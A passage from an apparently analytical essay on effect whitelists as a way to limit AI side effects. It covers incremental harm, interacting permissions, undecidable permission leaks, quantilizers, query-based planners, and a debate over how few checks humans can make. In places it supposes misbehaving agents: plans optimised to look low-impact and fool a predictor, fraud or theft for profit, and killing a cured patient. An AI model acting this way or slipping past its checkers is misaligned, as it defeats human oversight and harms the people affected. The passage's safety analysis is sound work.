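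The wearer can't feel any difference between neighboring settings, so they seem to have a good reason to advance every week. But settings that are far apart do feel different. If the wearer keeps advancing, they will eventually be in so much pain that they would gladly give up all the money, as much as $10 million, to return to setting 0.

A whitelist that allows "setting *n* becomes setting *n* + 1" for every *n* permits the climb from the lowest setting to the highest. The designer could not find the mistake by checking the entries one at a time, because the wearer would approve each of the 1,000 steps even after trying the settings before and after it.

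Quinn thought the wearer should choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and keep to it. This is hard to justify under the usual theory of rational choice, because at the stopping point the wearer would still prefer to take one more step. A whitelist can easily enforce a stopping point, though. If the designer leaves out "setting 50 becomes setting 51," the robot stops at 50 with $500,000. The designer only needs a stopping point that is low enough, not the best one. But to judge whether 50 is low enough, they have to compare it with setting 0, because they can't work this out from comparisons between neighboring settings, however many they make.

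The same thing can happen without a dial, as when an agent wears a vase away so slowly that no single change stands out from the noise. Comparing the vase with its original condition, instead of its condition a moment ago, would reveal the damage.

### One tree and a thousand

Felling one tree in a forest of 1,000 may be fine, but felling all of them is not, even though a robot that clears the forest repeats the same permitted change 1,000 times.

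Turner assumed that an agent would not need to identify objects at several levels at once, such as a forest, a tree in it and the tree's bark. But if the agent represents only trees, it does not represent the forest as an object that can become a clearing.

Adding a class for the forest may not help much. Suppose each felled tree moves 0.001 of the robot's probability from "forest" to "clearing," an unlisted transition. With a penalty weight of *w* = 5, the penalty is 0.005 per tree and 5 for the whole forest. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for each trunk, it does best to fell all 1,000 trees, for a net reward of 995.

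A more direct remedy is a quota on how often the agent may cause a listed change, for example "standing tree becomes felled tree, at most ten a year." Turner's quota allows only as many changes in total as would have happened without the agent, which suits broken plates but not timber. If storms fell three trees a year and the robot can't prevent this, the robot may not fell any.

The designer therefore has to choose a number, but only one for each entry, and if it is too low, the owner only gets less timber. A yearly quota alone does not protect the forest, though. If nothing grows back, one robot cutting ten trees a year will clear the forest in a century, and ten robots with the same quota will clear it in ten years. Even one robot could use its first year's quota on the ten trees that hold a hillside together.

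Several entries can also permit effects that use up the same resource. A robot could cut down ten trees, dig up ten more to move them elsewhere, and flood another ten while making a pond, all within its quotas. The designer could instead require that at least 900 trees remain standing. This covers every way of losing a tree, including storms and other robots, but what each entry permits then depends on how many trees are left.

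### Bleach and descaler

Even one change of each permitted kind can be unacceptable in combination if the changes affect each other. *The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) names the mistake of overlooking such interactions in ethics. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) illustrates the kind of argument Kagan criticized with an example from the philosopher James Rachels. One man drowns his cousin. Another man sets out to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Rachels thought the two men behaved equally badly, and inferred that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in euthanasia either. This inference holds only if the difference matters equally in every case.

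A designer makes a similar assumption if they see a robot bleach a sink, find nothing wrong with it and permit bleaching in general. Suppose the robot may also remove limescale with an acidic descaler. Each cleaner is fine alone, but bleach and acid together release chlorine gas, which is dangerous to breathe. The owner might score the results like this:

| | No descaler in the sink | Descaler in the sink |
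|---|---|---|
| **No bleach** | 0 | 1 |
| **Bleach** | 1 | −100 |

Preferential independence fails here, because bleaching is better than not bleaching in the first column and much worse in the second.

Many interactions make no difference to a whitelist. If the sink is nearly clean, bleach might add 0.1 units of value instead of 1, but using it is still acceptable. Interactions can also make a bad change acceptable, such as breaking a window to reach a child in a fire. A list that forbids this leaves out a useful change, as cautious lists do. The designer has to find the permitted changes that become unacceptable in some combination. So a whitelist doesn't require additive value, or even full preferential independence, as long as no permitted change becomes unacceptable because of what else has happened.

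Some philosophers think that examples like the sink do not refute additivity. Schwarz considers someone who thinks they ultimately want only to be rich and to be famous, but finds that the values of the two don't add up. This person may realize that they also want not to be both. Brown argues that many supposed counterexamples count overlapping parts twice, and that nearly any evaluation of wholes can be written as a sum if the parts are chosen properly. For the sink, the designer could give bleach a value of 1, descaler 1 and "both together" −102, for a total of −100.

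The sum is now correct, but only because somebody already knew about the chlorine. The whitelist equivalent is a separate class for a sink that contains both cleaners, with no entry that leads to it. A designer who doesn't know about the reaction can judge both entries correctly and still permit it. This weakens Turner's case that mistakes in a whitelist only cause missed opportunities, because a list can be dangerous even if no entry is dangerous alone.

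### Counting the circumstances

The designer could instead attach a condition to the entry, so that the robot may use bleach only if there is no descaler in the sink. But conditions multiply the number of judgments the designer has to make. If the acceptability of each of the 30 kinds of change in the dish example depended on five yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether a child is in the room, each change would need 2⁵ = 32 answers, or 960 altogether. With ten circumstances, the total would be 30,720. If each change depended on whether the robot had already caused each of the other 29, the total would be about 16 billion.

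Boutilier and colleagues designed CP-nets, or conditional preference networks, to express conditional preferences compactly. For each feature, a person names its parents, the other features that affect their preference about it. They rank the feature's possible values for each combination of the parents' values, all else being equal. In one example, a diner prefers red wine with vegetable soup and white wine with fish soup, so the soup is the wine's parent. In another, someone always prefers a black jacket to a white one and black pants to white ones, but prefers a red shirt if the jacket and pants match and a white shirt if they don't. They give one ranking for the jacket, one for the pants and four for the shirt, one for each combination of jacket and pants.

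Those garments make only eight outfits, so the reduction in answers is small. But thirty yes-or-no features have more than a billion joint outcomes, while a CP-net in which each feature has five parents needs at most 960 answers. The 960 answers in the dish example already include this kind of reduction, because the designer has said which five circumstances matter to each change and ignored all others.

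A cautious designer can reduce the work further by refusing every combination they have not considered. They might approve each change only when the kitchen is empty, the floor is dry and the other three circumstances are also favorable. That takes 30 approvals, and the other 930 combinations stay forbidden.

Neither method helps with a circumstance the designer forgets to name, such as Mei Lin's pregnancy in the spa booking described earlier. People often leave such conditions unsaid. Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one. He meant only that it would be better than a square table of similar height, wood and price. Similarly, an owner who says a robot may bleach the sink probably means an ordinary sink with nothing else in it.

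Even complete tables can be hard to reason about. In a CP-net with no cycles among its features, a computer can find the best outcome in linear time, but deciding whether one given outcome is better than another is NP-hard, according to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009). This means no known method is fast in every case. An agent can look up whether its next change is permitted without solving this problem, but a designer may need to solve it to find out whether a day of permitted changes could leave the house worse than before.

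### Permissions that leak

Computer security has a version of this problem in which the harm is easy to define. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) whether permitted operations could combine to give someone a right they should not have.

Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each user, program or file. Each cell contains rights, such as "read" or "own." A command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, performs a fixed series of steps. Each step adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a user or file. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give a friend the right to read it.

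A right leaks when a command puts it in a cell that did not contain it before. Many leaks are harmless, including the one to the friend, so the designer first removes trusted users from the table. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can leak a given right.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine for every system whether it is safe, meaning that a particular right cannot leak. Their proof uses permissions to imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with an unlimited tape. Each user represents one square of the tape and owns the user that represents the next. Rights that users have over themselves record the symbols on the squares and the machine's current state. Commands delete and add rights to reproduce each move, and create a new user whenever the machine needs more tape. One particular right leaks only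 if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every machine whether this will happen, so none can determine for every system whether the right will leak.

People can still prove that a particular system is safe, and the question is decidable for some restricted kinds of system. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which every command performs only one step, but they considered such systems unrealistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two. The question is also decidable if no command can create anything, because there are then only finitely many possible tables. In that case it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, adds that in the same year Jones, Lipton and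 Snyder presented a specific system whose safety a computer can decide in linear time.

A robot that handles a fixed set of objects, each with a fixed set of possible conditions, resembles a system that cannot create anything. A computer could check all 60 million joint states of ten dishes one by one, but not the roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ of 300 yes-or-no features. An office agent that can open new accounts and give them permissions is closer to the general case.

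*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a related result about AI agents that work together. Suppose one agent can read a customer list but cannot send email, and another can send email but cannot read the list. Neither can leak the list alone, but together they can. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this kind of combination for decades. In 900 records of tool use from public benchmarks, 42.6 percent contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. This figure shows that agents often combine capabilities, but it doesn't measure how often this does harm. Spera has filed a provisional patent on methods for checking such systems.

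In Spera's model, a computer can quickly find everything that a group of agents could do. It starts with their present capabilities, adds whatever these make possible and repeats this until nothing new appears. The method works because the set of possible capabilities is fixed and agents never lose a capability. A designer who used it for the sink would get a false warning about chlorine if the robot always rinsed the sink between cleaners, because rinsing would not remove any capability already added.

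The undecidability theorem does not support the information claim. It assumes the designer already knows which right must not leak, so the difficulty is predicting what the commands can do together. A designer with a full objective would also have to predict this.

The theorem also doesn't rule out checking one step at a time. Harrison and colleagues noted that it is easy to check whether the next command would leak a right. A robot could likewise check before each action whether that action would put bleach and descaler in the same sink. It wouldn't need to search every possible sequence of actions, but it would catch only the bad combinations that somebody had thought to name.

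### Where separate judgments can be trusted

Washing dishes is close to the ideal case. A clean dish is better than a dirty one whatever the condition of the other dishes, so the thousandth dish a robot washes is as much an improvement as the first. The designer may still want to limit how much water and detergent the robot uses.

Entries that permit small losses are less reliable, because the owner will tolerate only so many losses in total. Suppose there are 20 kinds of minor damage, such as chipped dishes and scuffed walls, and the owner would put up with five cases a month overall. A quota of just one a month for each kind would still allow 20 cases. The designer could set a shared limit of five, but this treats a scuff as equal to a chip. To treat them differently, the designer would have to decide how many scuffs are as bad as one chip, which means scoring outcomes again.

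When changes interact, the designer has to judge them together, but not necessarily all at once. A list of 30 entries has 435 pairs, and checking these would reveal the problem with bleach and descaler but could miss one that arises only when three changes are combined. The full list has more than a billion possible combinations, far too many to review by hand. But if the entries fall into six groups of five, and changes in one group never affect whether changes in another are acceptable, the designer has only 6 × 2⁵ = 192 combinations to check.

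That is a manageable number, but the designer has to be right that the groups are separate. Washing dishes and descaling the sink can interact, even though they might seem to belong in different groups. For example, the robot could leave a plate to soak in the descaler, and somebody could then eat from it.

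## Tasks whose intended effects are large

A robot can wash dishes with only two kinds of change on its list of permitted effects, but an agent that runs a business has to change what many people own, know and do. In 2018, a commenter on Turner's whitelisting proposal doubted that avoiding side effects would play any part in making such an agent safe.

### "Make money" and "win this war"

The commenter's two examples were instructions to make money and to win a war. An agent told to make money will make some people happy, which is usually good but can be done in bad ways. Its product may influence an election, but only through certain legitimate routes. It may exploit a quirk in the stock market but may not hack a bank. An agent told to win a war should kill only combatants, treat prisoners humanely and not let civilians come to harm through inaction. But it must not value civilian lives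 so highly that an enemy can always stop it with human shields.

Nobody can do these tasks without many side effects, so the agent has to choose the good ones, or at least the less bad ones. The commenter thought this would require a detailed model of the user's values. An agent with such a model could also wash dishes safely, so it would need no separate method for avoiding side effects.

This objection differs from the information claim because lists might be useless for large tasks even if a list for a dishwashing robot requires very little knowledge of human values. Even if the objection is right, lists could still be useful for tasks like dishwashing until designers can build a detailed model of anyone's values.

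### A safeguard in case the values are wrong

Turner replied that the objection assumes a fully aligned agent. Such an agent needs no further safeguard, but its designers may not know that it is aligned, so they may also want an off switch and a limit on its impact. Turner expected extreme plans to come with large side effects, so that penalizing those effects would limit the damage a misaligned agent could do, but added that whitelisting was not yet conservative enough for this role. In a footnote to the essay, Turner concedes that even an ideal whitelist could not align an unaligned agent, but points out that the same is true of an off switch.

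The commenter accepted that a list could serve as a backup, but noted that Amodei and colleagues had introduced avoiding side effects as a primary safety mechanism. Others hoped to use low impact to get useful work out of advanced AI before anybody knew how to give it the right values. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* separates these uses. In one, the designer tries to specify what people value and adds an impact penalty in case of mistakes. In another, the penalty limits the influence of an early AI with a narrow task. In his reply, Turner defends only the first use.

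Even a backup penalty has to be strong enough for the task, and "make money" has no natural stopping point. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for every $1,000 and loses 500 points for an unlisted change, such as taking money from a stranger's account. It will refuse to steal $400,000 but will steal $600,000. If the designer sets a target of $100,000 and caps the reward at 100 points, no theft is worth the penalty.

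The backup list also has to permit whatever the task requires. If the list for a business includes "another person's money becomes the owner's money," theft is a listed change and carries no penalty. Turner explained why a designer might want a list as well as a good objective, but not how to write such a list for a business.

### Effects downstream of success

Another participant in the discussion suggested using cause and effect to separate intended effects from the rest. A research agenda they co-wrote, Taylor and colleagues (2016), discusses an AI that builds a house for a homeless family. The AI should not tear down the neighbors' houses for materials. The family's better life is also a large effect, but it is the purpose of the task. An AI penalized for every large effect might build the house and then keep the family out of it.

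The agenda defines "follow-on effects" as those that result from achieving the goal. The family moving in is a follow-on effect because it depends on the house being finished, but the neighbors losing their walls is not, because that happens earlier. The AI would choose a plan that has the follow-on effects of success and few other effects. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that this sorting is imperfect. A badly designed house may later collapse, which would be an unwanted follow-on effect, and spending money on materials is acceptable even though it is not a follow-on effect.

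Yudkowsky's *low impact* shows why a designer can't simply permit every consequence of success. In its example, an AI has to paint all cars pink. People should be able to notice that their cars are pink, and the AI should not obscure their vision to prevent this. A rule that exempts all consequences of success would get this right. But the AI might paint the cars with self-replicating nanomachines that go on to eat some bystanders. If the rule exempts people's surprise at their pink cars because it follows from the painting, it seems to exempt the nanomachines' spread as well.

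Whether the AI is penalized for the spread of the nanomachines in the paint depends on how its causal model describes success. Suppose the model has one variable for the color of the car and another for what the paint is made of. The nanomachines spread because of what the paint is made of, not because the car is pink, so their spread is not downstream of the color and the AI is penalized for it. If the model has only the variable "car has its new coat," the spread is downstream of that variable and the AI is not penalized.

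More detailed variables would not help with harm that comes from the color itself. If the AI paints police cars and ambulances pink, other drivers may not recognize them or give way. This follows from the color as directly as the owners' surprise does.

Yudkowsky looked for a way to separate acceptable side effects from unacceptable ones without bringing in values. Most ways of painting cars pink lead people to notice, but only a few lead to spreading nanomachines, so the AI could avoid consequences that are unusual among the ways of doing its task. But this test would allow the confusion over ambulances, which nearly any pink paint would cause. Yudkowsky himself doubted the test for an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant, because people would want it to lean toward preventing any release of radioactivity rather than aim for the typical consequences of a shutdown.

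When the task is to make money, the harm usually lies in the means. Once the owner is $1 million richer, the effects that follow are whatever the owner does with the money. The people who paid lost the money before that, whether they bought something or the agent robbed them. Neither loss results from the task's success, so the causal rule treats the sale and the robbery alike.

The participant who proposed the rule recognized that making money has large effects, and suggested two checks. The AI would list the effects, such as a product sold and other people having less money, and apply a scoring function to see whether they seemed good. It would then check for future consequences that the listed effects did not explain. The participant thought "win this war" would be very hard to formalize, because winning is partly psychological and social. They preferred to give the AI specific military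 objectives.

The participant also admitted that this plan moves most of the problem into translating the AI's model of the world into human concepts. Effects on people's minds are particularly hard to translate. When a robot builds a house, for example, somebody sees it working, and it is unclear how to describe that effect formally. A business has many such effects, since it depends on what customers believe and want.

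### Telling honest trade from fraud

The first commenter did not see how the scoring function could separate acceptable ways of making money from unacceptable ones if it were anything less than a utility function. People want an AI to make money by inventing, manufacturing and selling useful gadgets, but not by hacking a bank, selling a biological weapon design to a terrorist, selling gadgets that may catch fire, or running a Ponzi scheme.

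The participant answered that the function should reflect what people want but, unlike a standard utility function, need not rank uncertain prospects by their expected value. If designers don't trust an AI with some decision, they may not want it to cause either X or the opposite of X.

In the election example, the designer can leave both "candidate A leads becomes candidate B leads" and the reverse off the whitelist without knowing which candidate would govern better. A score for outcomes alone cannot rule out both changes. If it rates one candidate's victory higher, the agent has a reason to help that candidate. If it rates both victories equally, the agent has no reason to avoid swinging the election whenever doing so helps it reach its goal.

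The participant's other example was the quantilizer, a design that Taylor proposed in 2015. As Taylor and colleagues describe it, a quantilizer ranks its possible actions by their probability of success and picks one at random from, say, the top 1 percent. Suppose an agent has 10,000 business plans, 10 of them frauds, and every fraud is more likely to reach the sales target than any honest plan. An agent that always picks the plan most likely to succeed will commit fraud. A quantilizer that picks from the top 100 plans will commit fraud 10 percent of the time, and one that picks from the top 1,000 will do so 1 percent of the time.

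The quantilizer reduces the risk without recognizing fraud, but only because frauds are rare among the plans it starts with. Taylor and colleagues named finding a suitable collection of plans as the main difficulty, since a random plan from it must be safe and a random plan from its top 1 percent must still do the job. If designers collect the plans of real businesses, frauds will be rare because most of the people who wrote the plans were honest. Information about human values would then come from the examples instead of a definition.

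The reply shows that the scoring function can be weaker than a full objective, but it doesn't show that the function can work without a way to recognize fraud. Still, an agent can know that a Ponzi scheme is a fraud without knowing how many frauds would be worth tolerating for a new medicine.

### A list for a cure and a list for a business

The pink cars show that "everything that follows from success" is too broad an entry. Yudkowsky suggested that, for some tasks, designers may need to list only a limited number of further effects and can then have the AI minimize all others. The example was curing cancer. For an agent that designs and manufactures a drug and hands it over to doctors, the list might look like this:

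- Raw materials become doses of the drug.
- A patient with the disease becomes a patient without it.
- Patients and their families learn that the patients have recovered.
- More people are alive than there would have been without the drug.
- The survivors use food, housing and other resources.
- Hospitals earn less from treating the disease.

The entries about survivors address a problem raised by one critic of Turner's proposal, who described an agent that cures a fatal disease and then kills the patient, because a living patient would eventually cause all sorts of unlisted changes. Turner attributed this behavior to clinginess and thought an agent that wasn't clingy would not have the problem.

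The list contains few value-laden words, partly because other people make the difficult judgments. Doctors and regulators decide which of a new drug's unwanted effects are acceptable. They also run the trials and ask patients for consent. If an agent ran the trials itself, its list would need to include "with consent".

A business that makes and sells gadgets needs the following changes, among others:

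| Change | What the entry also permits | Words that might exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Materials become gadgets | Gadgets that catch fire | "safe" |
| A customer's money becomes the owner's money | Hacking the customer's bank account | "with consent" |
| A person who doesn't want a gadget becomes a person who does | False advertising | "by honest means" |
| An investor's money becomes the firm's money | A Ponzi scheme | "with consent, after an honest account of the risks" |
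| A rival's customer becomes the owner's customer | Sabotaging the rival's factory | "by fair competition" |

The designer can replace some of these words with narrow factual conditions. "With consent" could become "after the customer presses the button marked *buy*," and "safe" could become "of a model that has passed a fire test." But the victim of a Ponzi scheme may have pressed a button too, so the designer would have to restrict the list further, perhaps by permitting only the sale of three tested gadgets, at posted prices, with advertisements that a person has approved.

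That list would be fairly safe, and it resembles the suggestion to give a military AI specific objectives instead of a whole war. But people would already have invented the gadgets, set the prices and written the advertisements, leaving the agent to do the work of a shop assistant. The more freedom the owner gives the agent to find new ways of making money, the more the list depends on words such as "honest."

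### Borrowing the words from law

Employers face a similar problem, since no employment contract describes everything a worker should avoid. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with such contracts. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because it does not cover rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop.

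Contracts work even when they leave things out, because courts and customs supply implied terms. Someone hired to carry boxes will walk around a vase that later appears in the way, although the contract doesn't mention vases. They expect that if they broke the vase, they would lose money, their reputation or the job, or feel ashamed.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want the AI to predict which actions the community would judge wrongful in the circumstances, and to weigh that judgment against taking them. They propose this instead of writing the community's norms and values into the AI, which they think is as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, people may not care about breaking the vase if the boxes contain medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, but they may care very much if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods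 and hinder their recovery.

A whitelist could borrow from the law with an entry such as "a customer's money becomes the owner's money in a sale that a court would uphold." The entry is short because statutes and past decisions contain most of what it means. The designer doesn't need a theory of why fraud is wrong or how much worse it is than shoplifting. The law also doesn't determine which of two lawful businesses would do more good, but a full objective would have to.

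Applying the entry would still require knowing a great deal about people, but not necessarily what each of them wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat predicting a community's rules and learning preferences as separate research programs, because the rules emerge from interactions among many people. Predicting rules suits language models, which predict average opinion about everyday norms better than the decisions of particular people. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offered their approach as a conjecture and did not build a system that uses it.

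One weakness of the borrowed words is that a court can act only on what somebody can prove. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an example from economics in which a repair shop pays its mechanics for each completed repair, so the mechanics mislead customers about what their cars need. It is easy to count repairs but hard to check a diagnosis. An agent that merely avoids punishment could mislead customers whenever nobody would find out. The entry would therefore have to refer to what a court would decide if it knew all the facts.

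Much of the law also works as a blacklist, so "lawful" could include a harmful scheme that no legislator has thought of. Broad legal concepts such as fraud and good faith cover some new schemes, but only because judges can apply them to cases nobody foresaw. The agent would have to predict how judges would apply them.

The law leaves some value judgments to the agent. The law of war prohibits attacks on civilians and requires humane treatment of prisoners, which covers part of the commenter's second example. But an attack on a military target that is likely to kill some civilians may still be lawful if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. When an enemy uses human shields, this rule specifies what the agent must compare, but not how many deaths are excessive.

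An agreement between the owner and the agent would also do little to protect anyone else. Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom*, distinguish the problem of making an AI serve its operator's goals from the problem of its effects on society. An agent that sells gadgets could follow all of its owner's instructions, and every implied term that favors the owner, while cheating customers. Consumer law protects those customers, but people may have no such protection from a harm that the law doesn't yet recognize.

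### Large effects, an ontology and values

Turner's "choose two" conjecture is that an impact measure cannot allow large effects while needing neither a ready-made ontology nor many assumptions about values. Turner thought attainable utility preservation might work without an ontology or much information about values, but only for small good effects. If the conjecture is right, designers who want an agent to achieve large effects without a ready-made ontology would need to tell it more about values.

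A whitelist needs an ontology, so the conjecture doesn't rule out one that allows large effects while assuming little about values. The drug list comes fairly close, as long as doctors judge the drug's unwanted effects and obtain consent. The business list comes close only if "fraud" and "consent" count as part of the ontology, like "plate" and "vase." An AI that has learned from court decisions may well have such categories. But they exist because people object to being cheated, and the conjecture doesn't say whether using them counts as an assumption about values. If it does, the business list has only one of the three features, allowing large effects.

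## Whether a list is easier to check than an objective

Even a list too narrow for an agent to run a whole business may be worth having if people can check it more reliably than they could check a full objective. Checking it means deciding whether each entry is acceptable, which somebody has to do, and making sure that the agent's plan causes only changes on the list, which a person or program can do.

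Checking whether a list permits the right effects depends on what people value. But once an owner has approved "dirty dish becomes wet dish," a computer can search a plan for unlisted changes without knowing why the owner approved that entry. The computer does need a model that correctly predicts what the plan will do. No algorithm can determine for every system what all the permitted commands could do together, but checking one finite plan is much easier.

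A full objective also needs two checks, because its scores could be wrong and the agent could choose a plan that scores badly. Suppose a robot chooses among 4 actions at each of 20 steps. A computer can check a plan against a list by looking at its 20 steps. To confirm that the plan scores higher than any other, the computer has to rule out about 1.1 trillion (4²⁰) alternatives. The difference is smaller in practice, because planning software can rule out most alternatives in groups, and a designer could accept any plan that scores above some threshold.

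### A planner that asks first

The planner that Zhang, Durfee and Singh described in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018) changes only what its user has permitted. It describes the world by features, such as the cleanliness of a carpet or the position of a box, and sorts them into three groups:

- Free features, which the robot knows it may change.
- Locked features, which it knows it may not change.
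- Unknown features, which the user has not told it about.

The robot treats unknown features as locked, so a policy is safely optimal if it earns the most reward among the policies that never reach a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. The robot finds such a policy by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under constraints. It solves for *x*(*s*, *a*), the expected number of times the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, with later times discounted. The safety constraint is *x*(*s*, *a*) = 0 for every action *a* in every state *s* where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

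The free features act as a coarse whitelist. Each of Turner's entries specifies the direction of a change, but a free feature may change in any way, so a robot allowed to dirty a carpet is also allowed to burn it. Zhang and colleagues mention narrower permissions, such as moving a box only a short distance, but leave them out of the basic method.

A robot this cautious may have only slow routes, so it can ask the user about some of the unknown features. Asking about all of them would be tedious, so it first discards those that could not affect its choice. In the main example, the robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a carpet. The others go through a door, and two also involve moving a box out of the way. The robot never asks about a third box or another door, because the best plan would not involve changing them, whatever the user answered.

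If the robot may ask about only *k* features, it chooses the questions with the smallest maximum regret. This is the most it could lose by asking them instead of some other *k* questions:

maximum regret of *q* = maximum, over *q*′ and *c*, of [ *u*(*q*′, *c*) − *u*(*q*, *c*) ]

Here *q* and *q*′ are sets of *k* questions, *c* is the set of features that the user would really let the robot change, and *u*(*q*, *c*) is the value of the best policy available to the robot after the user answers the questions in *q*.

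Suppose the robot already has a permitted route that takes 20 minutes. Crossing the carpet would take 4. Going through the door would take 14, or 8 if the robot may also move box 1, or 9 if it may also move box 2. The robot may ask about two features:

| Questions | Worst case | Minutes needed | Minutes after the best two questions | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | User allows only the door and box 1 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
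| Carpet and either box | User allows only the door and box 1 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Door and either box | User allows only the carpet | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Both boxes | User allows only the carpet | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The robot therefore asks about the carpet and the door. Permission to move a box would be useless without permission to open the door.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms of 6 by 6 squares, each with ten carpets placed at random. The robot generally did better by walking on carpets but did not know which ones it was allowed to dirty. It could ask one set of questions before it moved. The method always found the questions with the smallest maximum regret, and it needed much less computation than an exhaustive search. A faster, greedy method often did as well when the robot could ask very few questions or nearly all of them. The greedy method fell furthest behind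 when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

These experiments provide little evidence about how hard it is to write a good list, because the simulated users always knew the right answer. They do show that a robot can build up its list by asking only about changes that would help it. Poorly chosen questions may lead the robot to take a longer route than necessary, but they can't make it unsafe, because it still changes only free features.

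That guarantee depends on the user's answers and on the robot's model of its surroundings, which the method assumes is complete. The method also assumes that the user would permit or forbid each change regardless of the others, so it would not detect that bleach and descaler are dangerous together.

### Proving that a job can't be done

The 2018 method improves on a permitted route that the robot already has. If the robot has none, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) gives a way to find one, or to prove that none exists, with few questions. The robot starts with a probability that each feature is free and asks about one feature at a time.

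Suppose the robot has two possible routes. Both go through the same door, then one crosses a carpet and the other requires moving a box. The user will allow the door change with probability 0.5, and the carpet and box changes with probability 0.6 each. If the robot asks about the door first, half the time the answer is no and it can stop. Otherwise it asks about the carpet, and about the box only if the user refuses the carpet. The expected number of questions is 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7. If the robot instead starts with the carpet, because the user is more likely to allow that than the door, it needs 2.24 questions on average, since permission to cross the carpet is useless if the user then refuses the door.

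In the general method, the robot picks questions that should help with two proofs, since either could turn out to be the one it can complete. To prove the job impossible, it needs refusals that block every route, which here means either the door alone or both the carpet and the box. To prove the job possible, it needs at least one permission from each of these smallest blocking sets.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in rooms with 10 to 14 carpets, using 200 random layouts for each setting. Their two rules for choosing questions came close to the smallest possible average number of questions. Finding the best question exactly took about 41 seconds with 14 carpets, and both rules were much faster. The rules also worked well in rooms with 40 carpets, where computing an exact solution was infeasible.

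An advantage of a list is that if a job requires something the owner hasn't approved, the robot can stop and say so before it does anything. With a full objective, some plan always scores highest, even if people would reject every plan that does the job.

However, the method assumes that people understand the features they are asked about. This is reasonable for carpets and boxes but less so for the cancer cure, where a patient may have no idea whether to permit a 5 percent rise in thyroid-stimulating hormone.

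### Ten checkers and the thousandth alarm

A powerful AI's plan could change far more things than people have time to judge. In a discussion attached to *low impact*, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about what to do in that case.

Christiano suggested training the agent to predict people's objections, so that nobody would have to write out every prohibition. The agent would avoid changing a variable if it predicted that a person, when asked, would call the change problematic. He argued that even if the agent couldn't learn the value-laden concept "important change," it could learn the simpler concept "big change" and use that to predict which changes are important. If 1 percent of big changes are important, a reasonable learner should predict at least as well as a rule that gives every big change a 1 percent chance of being important. So it should do at least as well as an agent that was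 first taught an impact measure and then used it to flag big changes. Christiano also thought that learning from examples had a better track record than working out concepts by hand, and he doubted that low impact has a clean definition.

Yudkowsky replied that people can do only a limited amount of checking. If ten checkers can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day without getting careless, together they can examine 40 items in detail and 400 quickly. A catastrophic act that the AI identifies but ranks 1,000th in order of concern would go unchecked. Yudkowsky feared that any procedure strict enough to catch the disasters would also produce a huge number of false alarms, because the AI would lack the knowledge to tell real disasters from harmless acts.

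Christiano's figure shows the problem. Suppose a plan involves 1,000 big changes, each with a 1 percent chance of being important, so that ten are important on average. The predictions are as accurate as Christiano's argument requires, but the checkers can't use them to decide which changes to examine. If the team examines 440 changes chosen at random, it will reach only 4.4 of the important ones on average, and a quick check may miss some of those.

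With a whitelist, the other 560 changes would stay forbidden until somebody approved them. The shortage of checkers would delay the plan by a day or two instead of allowing a disaster. But a whitelist has this advantage only while the checkers keep examining what they approve, and an owner waiting for results has a reason to hurry them.

The two also disagreed about whether a learned predictor would keep working. Christiano said the main test was the change from a weak agent that proposes dumb plans to a smarter one that proposes cleverer plans, some of them partly optimized to look low-impact. Yudkowsky expected that a predictor nobody fully understood would fail at that point, much as the right pattern of static can fool an image classifier. He wanted people to understand explicitly what rule the AI had learned.

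A written list partly meets this demand because anyone can read it. But people can understand an entry without foreseeing everything it allows. For example, an entry that permits a robot to empty a wastebasket also permits it to empty the wastebasket into an aquarium, which readers might not notice until somebody points it out.

### What a proof can check

A mathematical proof could cover every consequence a model predicts, not just the 440 a team has time to check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods that aim at such proofs. (Dalrymple is davidad, who proposed the deontic sufficiency hypothesis.) A world model predicts what an AI's actions will do, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model, or puts a limit on the chance that it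 doesn't. An effect whitelist could serve as the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues arranged possible specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 3, people write rules by hand for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize. At level 6, the rules are still handwritten but cover safety comprehensively. Only level 7 encodes everything people might want in all contexts, which would include a full objective. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore assume that a specification can be useful without containing a full objective, but a classification in a position paper is not evidence that such a specification would be enough.

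Dalrymple and colleagues also required that an AI be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for a higher score. A whitelist, unlike an unbounded score, meets this requirement because a robot that has caused no unlisted changes cannot improve its record.

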